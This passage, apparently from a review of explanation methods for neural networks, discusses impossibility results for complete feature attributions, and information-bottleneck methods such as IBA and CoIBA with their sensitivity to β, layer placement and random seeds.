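SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Two models with a single input x show why completeness causes trouble. Suppose the input to explain is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. The first model outputs 2x. The second model's output rises steeply from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.25, then falls with a slope of −2, reaching 1 at x = 0.5. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But a slight increase in x from 0.5 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

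Bilodeau and colleagues show that, if a set of models is rich enough to include such shapes, no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing for every model in the set. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough. The scores might still help with a particular model, although the paper also reports failures on average over models. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which can be used to answer the question for very small changes.

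Sarpong and Commey describe the result too broadly, as if it applied to every feature-attribution method. IBA is not complete, because its scores are amounts of information, and raising β lowers their total without changing the model's output on any clean input. L2X and VIBI select *k* features, and *k* has no fixed relation to the output. The theorem probably does apply to what NIB implies about individual activations, because NIB is a form of Integrated Gradients.

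IBA is unsuitable for these questions even though it falls outside the theorem. Its scores are never negative, so they cannot show whether increasing an activation would raise or lower the output. A score of zero also does not show that the intact model is insensitive to a region, as the "either" model demonstrates. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly on inputs that answer it. For example, a bank can find out whether a higher income would help a loan applicant by changing the income and observing the output.

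*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The argument assumes only the Rashomon property, that equally good models can rely on different features. With the duplicated feature, one training run might produce a model that uses X₁ and another a model that uses X₂. A faithful ranking has to put a different feature first in each case, so it cannot also stay the same across models. This matters more to a scientist who wants to learn about the data from a model than to someone explaining one frozen model, where the ranking should change if the model does.

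### Stability across settings

An explanation is hard to trust if it changes with an arbitrary setting while the model stays the same. For one such setting, β, the CoIBA supplement reports how often two vision transformers still gave the correct label with the mask in place, counting only images they had classified correctly without it.

| β | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
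| 0.1 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 15.2% | 36.6% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The model's prediction holds over a hundredfold range of β and then collapses within the next factor of ten. In theory, the change should be sharp when the output is nearly certain. A user can detect a β that is too high by checking whether the model still predicts the same class. This check does not reveal a β that is too low, because the paper reports that below β = 1 the maps get worse but the predictions remain correct.

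The choice of layers matters most when the model is unsure. Starting CoIBA's bottlenecks at layer 8 instead of layer 4 lowered the insertion score by 3 points for ViT-B's confident predictions, but by 9 points, from 24.4 to 15.4, for predictions made with at most 20% confidence.

The bottlenecks' position within a layer also affects the score. A transformer layer contains a self-attention step followed by a small network that processes each token separately. ViT-B had an insertion score of 62.5 with the bottlenecks placed before self-attention, compared with 57.6 when they were placed before the small network. This 4.9-point difference is larger than CoIBA's 3.5-point lead over IBA on the same model, so a fair comparison between two bottleneck methods requires positioning both with equal care.

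Apart from M2IB, which has results over ten seeds, few methods have been tested for sensitivity to the random seed. Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM five more times on ResNet-50 with the same settings. Its scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.602, all below the 0.607 in their main comparison. Using the average of the five repeats would reduce its lead over RISE from 0.039 to 0.023.
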